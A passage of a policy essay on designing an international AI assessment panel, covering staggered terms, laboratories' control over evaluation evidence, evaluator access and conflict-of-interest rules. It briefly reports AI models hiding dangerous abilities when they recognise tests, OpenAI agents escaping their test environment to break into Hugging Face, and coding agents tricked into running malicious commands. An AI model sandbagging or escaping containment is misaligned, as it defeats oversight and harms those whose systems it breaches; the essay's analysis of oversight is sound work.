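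Short terms give panel members less time to grow close to the laboratories, but also make them look for their next job sooner. ProMarket notes that earlier studies found analysts biased toward their future employers during their last year in the job. That last year is a third of a three-year term but only a sixth of a six-year term. However, six-year terms give members twice as long to form friendships, and some of what they knew about laboratories will be six years old by the end. A paid cooling-off period would make short terms safer, since members could not go straight from the panel to a laboratory.

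### A 15-member panel with three-year terms

The panel also has to decide whether all its members should leave together. In this example, a 15-member panel needs eight votes to report that a model has crossed a threshold, and members decide independently. The evidence is balanced, so an impartial member has an even chance of voting to report. Members in their last year lean toward the laboratories by a tenth of a standard deviation, the size of the effect among credit analysts. If judgements are normally distributed, this lowers their chance of voting to report from 50 to 46 percent.

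| | All 15 replaced every third year | Five replaced every year |
|---|---|---|
| Members in their first year | 15, then 0, then 0 | Always 5 |
| Members in their last year | 0, then 0, then 15 | Always 5 |
| Chance that the panel reports the crossing | 50%, then 50%, then 38% | 46% every year |
| Appointment rounds needed to fill 8 seats | 1 | 2 |

A bias that is barely noticeable in one member cuts the panel's chance of reporting the crossing by 12 percentage points when all 15 members share it. Averaged over three years, that chance is about 46 percent whether members are replaced all at once or in thirds. Replacing them in thirds spreads the bias across the years without reducing it, so a laboratory cannot schedule a risky model for a year when the whole panel is looking for work or when every member is new.

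Staggered terms also give better protection against a government that controls appointments for a short time. If all 15 seats open in the same year, a government with one year of influence has a one in three chance of catching that year, and it could then fill the panel with allies for a full term. If only five seats open each year, it is certain to get those five but cannot reach the eight needed for a majority. Staggering does little against a government whose influence lasts two years, because it could fill ten seats.

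This protection also depends on the voting rule. If a finding needed 10 votes, a single round of five appointments would leave the government one member short of the number needed to block it. If it needed 12, one round would be enough.

Staggering also helps keep the panel's knowledge fresh. Under a cap of three members from laboratories, one could join each year straight from a company. At the start of any year, the panel would have one member whose inside knowledge was current, one whose was a year old, and one whose was two years old. If all three joined at once, their inside knowledge would all be two years old by the start of the third year. A one-year cooling-off period before joining would add a year to each of these figures.

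The International Court of Justice also has 15 members, five of whom are elected every three years to nine-year terms. To stagger the terms after the first election in 1946, the Secretary-General drew lots to decide which judges would serve for three, six or nine years. An AI panel could do the same with terms of one, two and three years, and the draw would prevent governments from giving the longest terms to their favourites. The five members who drew one year would barely have time to learn the work, so the panel's founders might let them serve a full term afterwards, as the only exception to a ban on renewal.

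## Can a panel judge systems that only their makers fully know?

Even if a panel staggers its members' terms and pays them to stay away from laboratories afterwards, it still needs evidence, and developers hold most of the evidence about their frontier models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

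A laboratory doesn't have to lie to benefit from this. It can influence a finding through what it lends and what it leaves unmentioned.

### From the model to the finding

Suppose a panel must decide whether an unreleased model can break into a well-defended network. The laboratory usually has more than one version of the model. An early version may attempt whatever its users ask, while a later one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If the laboratory lends the panel the later version, the panel will partly be measuring the refusals. The laboratory can truthfully say that it intends to sell this version, but a thief who got around the refusals would have the skill that the panel missed. If the panel's finding is supposed to trigger a halt in training, the panel must test a model that is still changing, and the laboratory can truthfully say that the model isn't ready for testing.

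The panel then needs time. A laboratory can report that outsiders tested its model even if it gave them only a few days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio says it narrowed its assessment and had only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

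Computing power limits a test in the same way. If a panel gives a model 200 tasks, lets it try each one 20 times and pays $100 per attempt, the test costs $400,000. These figures are invented, but long tasks for AI agents do use a lot of computing power. If a laboratory donates $100,000 in credits and the panel has no other funding, even this generous donation leaves the panel having to drop three-quarters of the attempts.

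Designing the test takes knowledge of the model. A model may do much better with the right tools and instructions, and its developer knows best which ones those are. The developer's engineers can answer every question the panel asks and still not mention a crucial setting. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The United Nations report warns that a model could then hide its dangerous abilities, either on a developer's instructions or by itself. Evaluators can check for this by training a second program to detect dishonesty from the activity inside the model. For a closed model, outsiders can do this only if the company gives them deeper access than customers have.

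Internal records could fill some of these gaps. Companies often release a model with a report called a system card, but NPR found that it can contain little detail about how they reached the results. A laboratory may have run the same test 40 times and published one result, and a panel that reads only the card would not know about the other runs.

Finally, if the model fails a test, the panel must decide whether it lacks the skill or the test was poor. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. The laboratory's engineers have watched the model for months and may sincerely believe it isn't capable. If nobody on the panel has comparable experience, the panel will have only the engineers' explanation.

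Small losses of evidence at each stage of an assessment add up. Suppose a system has crossed a capability threshold, and the evidence of this has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of five stages: the choice of version, the time and computing available, the test design, the records and the interpretation. If the chances are independent, the evidence reaches the finding intact only about a third of the time.

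### Whose evidence the UN Panel uses

Tucker and colleagues criticised the preliminary report for relying on the kind of evidence it warns about. They argue that the Panel should at least have explained how it corrects for this. The report's references partly support their criticism.

Judging by its citations, the Panel hardly depends on developers. The first two parts of its report, which introduce the subject and set out the main evidence, have 167 references, and only seven are pages on the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Four of those seven describe the companies' own safety policies, for which a company is the natural source.

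Developers' evidence matters more for the claims closest to a capability trigger. The Panel cites two tests on whether AI can do AI research, RE-Bench from the evaluator METR and MLE-Bench by OpenAI researchers. It adds that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75 percent of their new code. The only source for this is a Google blog post by the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about its annual conference for cloud customers. Nothing in the Panel's sentence shows that this claim about a whole industry comes from one company's marketing. The Panel also cites two Anthropic publications for its statement that nobody outside the developers verifies their risk thresholds.

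The most prominent capability figures come from a mix of sources. The Panel charts the best published scores on three sets of test questions but does not show who ran each test. One set comes from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake in 2025. Another is FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned. For evidence of AI systems' weaknesses, the Panel relies more on academics, such as those who tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

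Tucker and colleagues raise the same objection to estimates of how fast AI agents are improving, such as METR's. METR runs its own tests, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. This calls for caution, but an outsider's test with published methods is still better evidence than a chief executive's blog post. The Panel could not have replaced either with its own test, but it could have told readers which claims rested on outside tests and which on company statements.

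### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The Panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September 2026, covers the July attack in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the Panel of presenting a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because the company gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a tool for storing software), which they say shift the blame from the company to the model.

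The passages the critics quote from the brief do mention the company's responsibility, so they are less one-sided than the criticism suggests. The Panel's members explain that they use words like "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". They call civil liability "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible", though they add that it raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care. The critics make a better point when they say that the brief focuses mostly on alignment and technical controls. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she does not oppose the whole idea.

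Both descriptions of the attack can be true, because a company can build a weak test environment and also train a model that exploits it. A capability panel has to describe what the agents did, whoever was at fault, but the description it emphasizes affects how governments respond. They may fund more alignment research, much of it inside laboratories, if they see a technical mystery, or make the company pay for the damage if they see negligence.

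Access may have influenced the brief's emphasis. The brief draws partly on METR's investigation, for which OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records. That investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Investigators who read thousands of messages between agents, and few between managers, will naturally write more about the agents. This is an inference, and there is no evidence that OpenAI selected records to produce that result.

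### When a government closes the door

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

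The administration reversed its decision in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC calls the block a ban, while The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes a request to developers. None of these reports mentions a legal order. A mere request would be more worrying for a panel, because it would mean a government could close access without passing a law or explaining itself in court.

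Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had a close alliance with the United States and a minister who could press its case, while the UN Panel would be asking for help from a US government that voted against appointing its members.

The US government had already restricted access in June. Tucker and colleagues describe a Commerce Department export-control directive that made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. NDTV Profit reports that earlier in the year the government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Such a rule would exclude all but two members of the UN Panel, judging by their listed nationalities.

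Governments have a legitimate reason to control who handles a model that can attack computer networks. But if a month-long block on the panel's access covers the weeks before a release, the panel can't warn anyone in advance.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on a laboratory's staff, who know which records exist and where the weak points are. In October 2026, three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, publicly disputed the company's reasons for dismissing them the week before. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

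Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

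OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They deny that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They add that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside organisations and that the company is finalising contracts with external assessors. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources say the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

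Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company is entitled to punish real leaks, and an evaluator that encouraged them would soon lose its access. But the dismissals can discourage cooperation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Balesni says former colleagues fear that the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026). OpenAI has not said what the breach was, so its remaining staff have to guess which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, and many will probably say less than the rules allow.

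### Conditions for evaluators inside laboratories

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with an ongoing position and access inside a laboratory. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions.

| Condition | What a laboratory could no longer do |
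|---|---|
| The company does not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on the findings | Reward a mild report with a consulting contract |
| Several organisations take part and may say where they disagree | Choose one friendly evaluator and cite it alone |
| Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after time-limited redactions for a few listed reasons | Keep a bad result secret through a confidentiality agreement |
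| The company does not retaliate, and funding continues after unflattering findings | Sue or starve an evaluator that embarrasses it |
| Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private talks with staff | Decide which records and people the evaluators see |

Anthropic's first arrangement appears to fail the first condition. In September it announced that it would embed staff from Accenture, a consulting firm that, as NPR points out, also promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Anthropic also pays for the work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement may come closer to meeting the fifth condition, because the Accenture team will have access similar to an employee's.

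Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from more demand for their services. One signatory, Hoda Heidari, is a member of the UN Panel. The conditions would still remove many of the laboratory's opportunities to shape a finding. Redactions are probably the largest remaining gap for an international panel. Companies could still remove details to protect security and public safety, such as an account of how a model breaks into a power grid. A panel that received only the public version might get the conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

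Better access also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluators. They identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86 percent), they found no public record that the company had both taken a specific and proportionate measure, such as adding a safeguard, and credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings that the researchers could track, but only one case involved binding action.

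The count probably understates how often companies respond, because a laboratory that fixes a problem quietly, or without saying who found it, counts as not having responded. Casper has also long advocated deeper access for auditors and signed the Evaluator Forum's letter. But the lack of a public record is itself a problem for a panel. If a panel reads in an evaluator's report that a model helped with a dangerous task, it usually cannot learn whether the developer has since fixed the weakness.

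### Why the ozone panel could seat industry engineers

The best case for trusting industry experts comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and foams and as solvents. To find out how much faster they could cut back, they set up what became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Many of the experts on its specialist committees were engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives these committees much of the credit for the speed of this progress.

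The committee on halons, gases used to put out fires, shows what insiders can contribute. Many experts had thought halons almost irreplaceable. The committee's fire-protection specialists pointed out that little of the gas was used on fires and most escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Users could avoid most of these losses and recycle existing stocks for the remaining uses. Rich countries ended halon production in 1994, two years before they stopped making CFCs.

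The companies had different interests, which made it hard for any of them to mislead the rest. Electronics firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom bought CFCs to clean circuit boards and were happy to stop if something else worked. If a chemical producer had claimed that no alternative existed, an engineer from an electronics firm could have described the one in her factory. Others could have tested her claim by washing a board and checking it for residue.

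Some producers also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out, and a ban would create a market for its replacements. This commercial interest sped up the phase-out but also influenced what replaced CFCs. The substitutes included hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

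The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses with no feasible alternative. Governments applied for exemptions with data largely from growers, and a committee of the technology panel reviewed the applications. Whether an alternative worked depended on the local soil, climate and pests, so a committee member in another country could not easily check a grower's claim. A few groups, such as California's strawberry growers, stood to lose a lot. For 2005 the United States obtained exemptions for about 35 percent of its 1991 consumption, to be supplied partly from stockpiles, although the treaty had limited it to 30 percent in the two years before. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that governments were protecting their growers. The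 exemptions later shrank, and the American ones had almost ended by 2017.

In AI, the conditions hold better for some questions than others. Laboratories compete, and security companies have containment and monitoring tools to sell. If one laboratory claimed that it could not isolate a model from the internet, a rival's engineer could explain how her company does it. But nobody sells a substitute for training a larger model, and a worldwide halt would cost every leading laboratory money. Rivals also cannot test each other's unreleased models as an electronics firm could test a solvent. A finding on such a model would resemble a methyl bromide exemption, because the party that wants to continue would hold the evidence.

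The ozone treaty also assigned the question of whether CFCs were dangerous to a separate scientific panel, not to industry engineers. The panel was made up mainly of university and government researchers, who could measure the atmosphere without any company's permission. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples from remote stations to show that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI panel has no comparable way to detect a dangerous model inside a data centre, but it could still divide the work in the same way, with laboratory engineers advising on how to contain models and others deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

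### What would reduce the dependence?

A legal right of access would help most, because every other remedy is weaker if a laboratory can refuse. The EU's AI Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. California recently passed two laws on independent verification organisations and AI auditors, CNBC reports, but registering an auditor does not oblige a company to admit one. A useful right would cover unreleased versions and internal test records, and set a minimum time for testing.

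Companies will object that inspectors could expose their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this concern in its most intrusive inspections, called challenge inspections, which one state requests of another. The host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter. A panel could likewise choose at random which training logs to open, so that a laboratory could not prepare only the harmless ones. The convention's rules remain largely untested, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Any right to enter a laboratory would also depend on the law of its home country, whose government could later revoke that right.

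A panel with its own staff and computing power could design tests and interpret results without the laboratory's help. Twenty engineers at $300,000 a year would cost $6 million. Testing 12 models at $400,000 each, the figure from the earlier example, would add $4.8 million, bringing the total to just over half of a $20 million budget. Getting access to closed models is harder than paying for the work. To run one on its own computers, the panel would need a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and laboratories would reasonably worry about theft. The panel could instead bring its own tests to a secure room at the laboratory, after practising on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

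A second team that works independently can catch the first team's mistakes but not a problem with what the laboratory gave them both. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the laboratory supplies a version whose dangerous skill no tester can detect. Otherwise, each team has a 12.5 percent chance of missing the skill. One team would then miss it 30 percent of the time, and two teams would both miss it 21 percent of the time, but even ten teams could not bring the risk below 20 percent. It would be better to let one team choose a version from the laboratory's records and test it.

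The easiest improvement would be to label evidence, which the UN Panel could do without anyone's permission. It could state beside each claim about capabilities who ran the test, who chose the version tested and whether the developer could review the text. The sentence about AI-written code would then carry a note that the claim came from Google. Labels would not make weak evidence stronger, and they might lead readers to wrongly dismiss everything a laboratory publishes. A company that reports a dangerous ability may be admitting something against its interest, or it may be advertising, as Tucker and colleagues suspect of laboratories that publicise their models' misbehaviour.

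Protected channels would let laboratory staff tell a panel what the official answers left out. Since 2026, California has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to an international panel, so the countries that host laboratories would have to add it. They would also need to protect ordinary conversations with evaluators, since an employee may not know that an answer is important when she gives it. A written list of the subjects staff may discuss would protect both employees and the company, because the company could still punish someone who handed over customer data.

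An employee may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a rival could use the channel to submit a false report. The panel should therefore treat a report only as a reason to investigate. If an engineer says that the laboratory withheld 39 of 40 test runs, the panel can ask for all 40 without revealing who told it, but only if many people knew about the runs. If only two did, the laboratory would know from the request whom to suspect, and the panel might have to hide it among requests for records of a dozen other tests.

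## How well do conflict-of-interest rules work?

Most expert bodies have conflict-of-interest rules, which work in four steps. Candidates declare their interests, reviewers examine the declarations, the body publishes some or all of them, and the reviewers then clear each candidate, restrict what the candidate may do, or refuse the appointment. The usual restriction is recusal, which means that a member withdraws from a matter in which they have a conflict of interest.

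### From declaration to exclusion

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates for the EU's AI panel to list five years of jobs, advisory posts and research support, including non-financial support and support given to their institution. Candidates also had to declare shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's work, and any relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

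The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, a year after the InterAcademy Council's review recommended one. The policy covers only current interests (IPCC, 2024). A pending job application counts, but a possible future application does not, so the policy does not cover most of the hopes of future jobs that seem to have made patent examiners lenient. The European Medicines Agency (2024), which assesses drugs for the EU, is stricter. A committee member who intends to join a company must report it immediately, even before signing a contract, and the Agency then stops the member from doing any further work.

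The people who review conflicts of interest are usually insiders. Commission staff review the declarations of the EU panel's members, so the office that receives the panel's alerts also helps decide who is fit to work on them. At the IPCC, senior scientists review the authors for conflicts, and difficult cases go to a committee of the organisation's elected leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies.

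All these reviewers depend heavily on what candidates disclose. American medicine has a way to check disclosures, because since 2013 drug companies have had to report their payments to doctors in a public database. Cole Wayant and colleagues (2018) compared the database with what cancer specialists had disclosed in articles about drug trials, and found that about a third had not disclosed all their payments. AI has no comparable register, but governments could create one by requiring laboratories to list the academics they give money or computing credits to.

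The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests, and its committees' minutes record the restrictions on members. The EU's AI panel also publishes its members' declarations. The IPCC keeps its disclosure forms confidential and destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle. But if it lets an author with an unresolved conflict continue because of a unique contribution, it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

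The WHO's cancer agency, IARC (2019), publishes only the conflicts it considers significant, next to the names of the people attending a meeting. For example, in the list for its *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), IARC disclosed that the American Beverage Association had paid one participant's employer, a consulting firm, to prepare comments and cover her travel as an observer. Readers can then consider this when judging her comments.

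| Body | Who reviews declarations | What the public can see | Main alternative to exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its own senior scientists | Only unresolved conflicts that it tolerates | Selling the interest, or recusal |
| IARC | Its staff | Significant conflicts | Attending without drafting or evaluating |
| European Medicines Agency | Its staff | All declarations | Recusal, or testifying as a witness |
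| EU AI panel | European Commission staff | All declarations | Exclusion from some meetings, drafting or votes |
| UN Panel | No reviewer announced | No declarations as of July 2026 | None announced |

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members of the UN Panel must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. The page does not mention who reads the disclosures, whether the public will see them, or when a member must step aside. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 that the Panel's first report came without any declarations of members' interests. They asked for full declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal. The Panel does not appear to have published a policy since.

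The public can read Yoshua Bengio's declaration of interests as an ordinary member of the EU panel, but not as co-chair of the UN panel. This lack of public declarations matters more for the four UN members who work for American technology companies. The EU panel's rules would have excluded them, because they bar employees of companies that provide AI systems.

### Three candidates

How strict a policy is depends on the candidate. The table applies three sets of rules to three hypothetical applicants to an assessment panel. The first is a professor whose university receives $200,000 a year in computing credits from an AI laboratory for her research. The second runs a state AI institute, which tests models for a government that wants its country's laboratory to succeed. The third left a laboratory four years ago and still owns $300,000 of its shares. For the European Medicines Agency's policy,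 the table treats AI laboratories as if they were drug companies.

| Candidate | IPCC | European Medicines Agency | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with computing credits | Declares them in confidence and probably serves | Serves, but cannot lead the assessment of that laboratory's models | Declares them publicly; the Commission may restrict or refuse her |
| Head of a state AI institute | Declares the post in confidence and serves | Serves, but steps aside when the institute's own work comes up | Declares the post publicly and probably serves |
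| Former researcher with shares | Sells the shares or steps aside | Cannot serve until he sells the shares | Declares them publicly; the Commission may restrict or refuse him |

Whether the professor is excluded can depend on who received the credits and who signed the agreement. If the laboratory gave the credits to her personally rather than to her university, the European Medicines Agency would treat them as a financial interest and exclude her from all its work. The European Commission's regulation bars panel members from having a contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, so she would be at risk if she had signed the agreement herself. The call for candidates omits the condition about independence and bars any contractual relationship. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, though the Commission presumably does not apply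 it that way.

The former researcher's old job would not count against him at the IPCC, which ignores past interests, or at the European Medicines Agency, where restrictions on former employees last three years. He would still have to declare the job in the EU. The shares are the more serious problem. Selling them would solve it, but shares in a company not listed on a stock exchange can be hard to sell quickly.

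A candidate who used to work for an AI company might have signed an agreement not to criticise it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. A panel should ask about them, since a candidate who lists only jobs and investments might leave them out.

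### Ties to governments

The head of the state institute passes all three sets of rules most easily, although her employer could dismiss her for an unwelcome finding. The rules were written mainly to deal with money from companies. The European Medicines Agency's policy covers companies and research organisations, and would restrict her only because her institute does research. The Agency could hardly exclude people for government ties, because governments appoint most of its committee members.

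IPCC authors must declare official posts, and they should not approve text on a government's behalf if they helped write it. But the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict as the chance of a "direct and material gain" for the individual, and a civil servant who protects her country's laboratory may gain only her minister's approval. If reviewers are worried about a candidate, they may also let the government that nominated the candidate discuss the matter with them.

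Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, members of the EU panel must not seek or take instructions from anyone, including governments. The European Commission's ban on links to providers would also exclude the institute's head if the institute had put its own model into service, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities. If the institute only tested other people's models, she would just have to declare her post.

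This leniency has a practical reason, since a ban on state employees would exclude too many experts from a panel. But a panel could ask more precise questions, such as who can dismiss the candidate, whether the government owns part of a laboratory, and whether it can withdraw a security clearance the candidate needs for work. The answers would have helped settle Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee.

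### How conflicted experts voted on medicines

The best evidence on whether financial ties affect a panel's votes comes from committees that advise the FDA, the American drug regulator. As *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* explains, the FDA does not ban members with financial ties. It can waive a conflict if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk.

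*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On average, 13 percent of each committee's members had a financial interest in a company whose product was under review, according to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog.

Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the company, these ratios would imply chances of about 60 and 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

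The study does not prove that the money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. But a committee full of such experts would lean the same way whether or not the money had influenced them. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that regulators who simply count ties "will lose some good along with the bad".

The result for members with several ties is encouraging for an AI panel that has to compare laboratories. A professor who uses credits from three laboratories has less reason to favour any one of them. But if the panel had to decide on a worldwide halt, all three ties would give her a reason to oppose it, because it would hurt every laboratory she has ties to.

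Other researchers have argued that these conflicts have little practical effect on the outcome of votes, in a paper that Gaffney (2015) reports on in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) had earlier studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting. Removing every member with a conflict would not have reversed the result at any of them.

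These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because a few biased votes seldom decide the outcome. If a 15-member committee needs eight votes to approve a drug, and each member independently has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the committee has a 50 percent chance of approving it. That rises to 54 percent if two members have ties only to the manufacturer and each is 60 percent likely to vote yes. If those two also sit on the company's advisory board and each is 83 percent likely to vote yes, it rises to 64 percent. Two votes make almost no difference when the other members mostly agree.

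Conflicts of interest would matter more if a larger share of members had them. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cites a newspaper investigation of FDA drug committees from 1998 to mid-2000. At the 102 meetings about a specific product, a third of the experts had a conflict.

Close votes are also the ones people dispute. In December 2011 an FDA committee voted 15 to 11 that the benefits of a group of contraceptive pills, including Bayer's Yaz, outweighed their risks. Journalists later reported that at least four members had ties to manufacturers of these pills. If all four voted yes, their recusal would have left an 11 to 11 tie. *Red Tape Tightrope* (2014), an American law review article, discusses the case in its section on the arguments for stricter rules.

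The FDA had also barred Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen from voting, because he had publicly advised women not to take Yaz. The IPCC would probably have let him take part. Its policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, which it defines as a strong view that the person does not stand to gain from. The IPCC deals with bias by choosing authors with different views. An AI panel would need the same distinction, since many leading researchers have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. If signing one disqualified them, a laboratory could remove its best-informed critics without disputing their findings.

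The FDA has paid less attention to members who are not scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that these members may belong to groups that drug companies partly fund. Campaigners on an AI panel should therefore declare who funds their organisations.

### Can disclosure make advice worse?

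Disclosing a conflict of interest is supposed to make people more careful about the advice they receive, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found in an experiment with 147 students that it could do the opposite. Some students guessed the value of the coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students examined the jars more closely and gave them advice.

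The researchers paid one group of advisers more when the guesser was accurate, and the others more when the guess was high. Some guessers were told that their adviser would profit from a high guess. The jars held about $18 on average.

| How the advisers earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| From high guesses, without telling the guesser | $20 | $17 |
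| From high guesses, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have expected the guessers to discount their advice, or felt that guessers who had been warned could look after themselves. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough. After disclosure, the average guess was close to the true average, but individual guesses were further off, so guessers who knew about the conflict earned less than those who did not.

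Later studies confirmed the effect but also found ways to limit it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found similar results in experiments that included estimating house prices. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) found that experience and reputation weakened the harmful effect. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict avoided it more often if they knew they would have to disclose it.

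Unlike the students, panel members argue with colleagues who can see the same evidence, and they have a reputation to lose. The experiments are more relevant to governments that read a panel's finding but, like the guessers who saw the jars only briefly, cannot check what they are told. A minister who learns that one of 15 members owns shares in a laboratory cannot tell how much that member changed the text. A reviewer who can make the member sell the shares or leave the room is better able to act on that information. Publication is still useful because it lets outsiders see whether the reviewers are doing their job.

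### The influenza pandemic of 2009

The WHO's handling of swine flu shows what can happen when an expert body keeps its members' ties secret. On 11 June 2009 its director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee. Several European governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration worked much like a capability trigger. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, and France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated only about six million people.

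Drug companies had profited from the WHO's declaration of a flu pandemic in June 2009, and critics wanted to know who had recommended it. The WHO had named only the chair of its advisory committee, arguing that secrecy protected the other members from outside pressure. It published the remaining names when it declared the pandemic over in August 2010, so outsiders could not have objected to those members before the 2009 declaration. Several members had disclosed ties to companies that made vaccines or flu drugs.

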